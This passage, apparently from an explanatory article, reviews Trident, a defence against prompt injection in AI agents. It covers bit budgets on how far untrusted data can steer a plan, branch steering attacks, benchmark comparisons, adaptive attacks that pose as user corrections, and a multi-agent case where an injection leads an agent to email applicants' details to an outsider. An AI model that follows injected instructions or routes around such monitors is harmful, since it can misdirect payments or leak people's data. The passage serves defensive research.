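traces. The proof works by counting. An answer with $n$ possible values can split one history into at most $n$, and it costs at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Multiplying the possibilities therefore corresponds to adding the charges.

Suppose the administrator allows 4 bits of influence and 2 bits of feedback for the caterer's email. The limit is then $2^6 = 64$ traces. The form uses $1 + 1.58$ bits of influence and one bit of feedback for its status, and the payment's status uses another bit of feedback. The total is 4.58 bits, or $2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$ combinations. The remaining 1.42 bits of influence are enough for another yes-or-no question, but no feedback is left to report whether the question succeeded.

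The actual number of traces is even smaller, because some combinations never occur. *Trident* counts ten for this job, which matches one trace in which the form fails, three in which it reports no invoice but names a vendor, and six in which a payment to one of three vendors succeeds or fails.

Real tasks use many more bits. In one recorded run, the agent compared two suppliers' offers and paid the better one, using 10.8 bits of influence and 4 of feedback. More than half of the influence, 6 bits, was counted for the number of records in the reply to the payment. The median run in Trident's main test used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 of feedback, depending on the model. Even the low ends of these ranges add up to 24 bits, which corresponds to $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, traces. The paper suggests basing the budgets on successful runs without attacks, which would allow at least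 49 bits in total, or more than 500 trillion traces.

At that size, the bound offers little reassurance about any particular attack. It is more useful for narrow jobs that need only a few answers. The researchers set the budgets high enough not to interfere, and none ran out during the evaluation, so the results below come from hiding text, enforcing policies and asking the user.

### A small choice can include a harmful plan

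If a single bit of untrusted data chooses between two plans, an attacker who controls that bit can cause harm whenever one of the plans is harmful. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner, and the agent clicked it while following a step in its own plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a defense that sets limits for each branch in advance. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attack cases.

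Trident relies on the root policy to limit the harm untrusted data can cause. Every call must satisfy that policy, whichever trace the attacker selects, so the harm depends on what the administrator allowed. In the caterer example, an attacker who fully controls the reader's answers can name the wrong vendor and inflate the amount, but the worst result is a $5,000 payment to one of the three vendors on file. A stranger gains nothing from that payment, but a dishonest caterer could overcharge by thousands of dollars.

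The number of traces does not reflect the overcharge, because the amount stays behind a handle and payments of $1,800 and $5,000 can belong to the same trace. Only a cap on the amount protects against the overcharge, and the user can lower that cap by writing "at most $2,500" in the request.

The task ceiling offers less protection than it appears to. When a call satisfies the root policy but not the narrower ones, the monitor asks the user if any argument is untrusted and otherwise approves the call itself. An attacker who used a few yes-or-no answers to steer the planner might therefore get one of the user's own files shared within the company, limited only by the root policy. The tests included 16 attacker goals that needed no value from the attacker, such as deleting a user's file. No attack with such a goal succeeded without a request to the user, but the possibility is a good reason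 to write a strict root policy.

### Results on AgentDojo and ReplanInject

The original *AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and chat software, and 629 security tests. Only 20 of its tasks are data-dependent, so a system that fixes its plan in advance can do well on it. The researchers therefore wrote ReplanInject, whose 45 tasks all require the agent to read untrusted content. In 43 tasks, that content decides part of the plan. Each task has two possible attacker goals and four styles of injection, which gives 360 attacked runs. The researchers ran the whole set three times.

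In tests with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, Trident completed 54% to 74% of the ReplanInject tasks under attack. The table covers the two models that the researchers ran with every system. They granted every approval request, so an attack counts as successful here even if it needed an approval.

| System | GPT-4.1: tasks completed under attack | GPT-4.1: attacks that succeeded | Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed under attack | Sonnet 4.5: attacks that succeeded |
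|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 35.4% | 33.1% | 55.7% | 7.0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals are secure here mostly because they do so little. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker but depended on untrusted data. FIDES with approvals comes closest to Trident, and it completed more tasks than Trident with Sonnet 4.5. But its planner read free text from untrusted sources in most runs, and after that the user's approval was the only check, whereas in Trident even an approved call must satisfy the root policy.

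Trident does poorly on requests like the caterer's, which its averages don't show. In 18 of ReplanInject's tasks, the content determines which actions to take. Trident completed only 22% to 41% of the attacked runs on these, depending on the model. On the other 27 tasks, it completed 89.5% with Sonnet 4.5. Of 48 failed runs examined, only one failed because the planner needed hidden text. In most of the others, a model chose the wrong record, gave a wrong answer or stopped early, so better models should help.

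Trident can also lower task completion when there is no attack, or when the model already resists the attacks. With GPT-4.1, it completed 60.7% of ReplanInject tasks without an attack, compared with about 86% for the undefended agent. On AgentDojo, Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack without any defence, and adding Trident lowered its completion rate under attack from 86.8% to 82.4%.

The evaluation favours Trident in two ways. Trident's developers designed ReplanInject around the weakness they wanted to fix, and they ran CaMeL and Progent with policies written for AgentDojo. They also avoided the newest models, which resist the injections in both benchmarks. This makes a defence's effect easier to see, but leaves open how much Trident would help a firm that already uses a frontier model. *AgentDyn* (2026), another benchmark for tasks that change as the agent works, has the same limitation because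 its attacks are relatively weak against the latest models.

### Approvals and adaptive attacks

Trident asked for about one approval per attacked ReplanInject run. Of these requests, 6% to 9% showed the attacker's call, and the rest were for legitimate parts of the job. Assuming the user rejects every request that shows the attacker's call, no attack on ReplanInject succeeded with any of the four models.

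Few users are that careful. If they wrongly approved one in ten of those requests, at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed. But Anthropic's testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands. At that rate, the share of attacks that succeed would be close to the 3% to 5% seen when the researchers approved every Trident request. Trident's requests are rarer and show the source of each argument, which should help users judge them.

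The researchers also tested attacks designed specifically against Trident, using GPT-4.1. An automated search that repeatedly rewrote the most successful injections succeeded in 6.3% of runs when every request was granted. The strongest attack, which presented the attacker's value as a correction to something the user had requested, succeeded in 10.0%. Another attack split the harmful action into eight parts to overwhelm the user with requests, but the number of requests hardly changed. In every successful attack, the user was shown the call before it ran.

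The root policy contributed less to these results than its role in the theory would suggest. When the researchers replaced their own root policies with generic ones, which allowed all reading and required the task policy or an approval for any change, the share of attacked runs that GPT-4.1 completed fell from 54.2% to 52.5%, and the share in which the attack succeeded rose from 4.1% to 5.8%. On this benchmark, a careful root policy helped mainly by refusing some calls that would otherwise have gone to the user, and it matters more when the user's judgement fails.

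A ReplanInject run cost $0.10 to $0.24 with Trident, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent. Runs with Trident took an average of 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Sonnet 4.5. The defense is worth the money and time when an agent handles an invoice of several thousand dollars, but not when it sorts newsletters.

### When one agent instructs another

A defence that protects each agent can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send one colleague a summary of job applicants. An injection in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The second agent then put the summary in its written instructions to the third, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Their repair sends instructions and data through separate channels.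 On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the repair. The repair made little practical difference, but without it CaMeL's guarantee did not hold for the combined system.

Trident avoids this by giving all the agents one monitor and one pair of budgets. Handles stay sealed when an agent passes them on. In a single test with 90 attacks, one succeeded when every request was granted. *Kaer* (2026) applies a related idea to plans that need repair. An untrusted agent can report a failure only as one of a limited set of conditions, so it can influence the new plan without dictating it.

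### What the proofs cover

The researchers proved two results and checked them in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. First, every executed call satisfies the root policy, and only a policy change the user confirms can add permissions after the task starts. The second result is the limit of $2^{\beta+\sigma}$ traces. Neither result depends on a language model behaving well, so both count as guarantees about an independent control.

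The proofs apply to a formal model of the monitor. The researchers used another tool to verify selected routines in the Python program, including those that enforce policies and count bits. They have not verified the rest of the program, so an error there could still break a guarantee that holds in the model.

The theorems also rest on assumptions about what happens outside the monitor. Tools must accurately report where data came from and everything they read or change. Suppose a company treats its vendor records as trusted, but a web form lets suppliers edit their own bank details. An attacker can use that form to put a new account number in the record, and the template will accept it. Trident guards against one version of this problem by treating anything an agent wrote in an earlier task as untrusted.

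The proofs take the root policy as given, so they don't rule out attacks that the policy allows. Only one AgentDojo attack succeeded without the user being shown the tool call. It asked the agent to visit a web page, which the root policy for that group of tasks allowed. The proofs also cover only what the agent does, not what others can learn from its actions. For example, accepting an invitation reveals to the sender that the user is free at that hour.

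Finally, the proofs assume a trustworthy user and approval screen. A forged click like the one in Claude for Chrome would break that assumption, as would an attacker who persuades the user to approve a bad payment. The limit on traces holds the user's decisions fixed, so it does not count influence that reaches the plan through the user.
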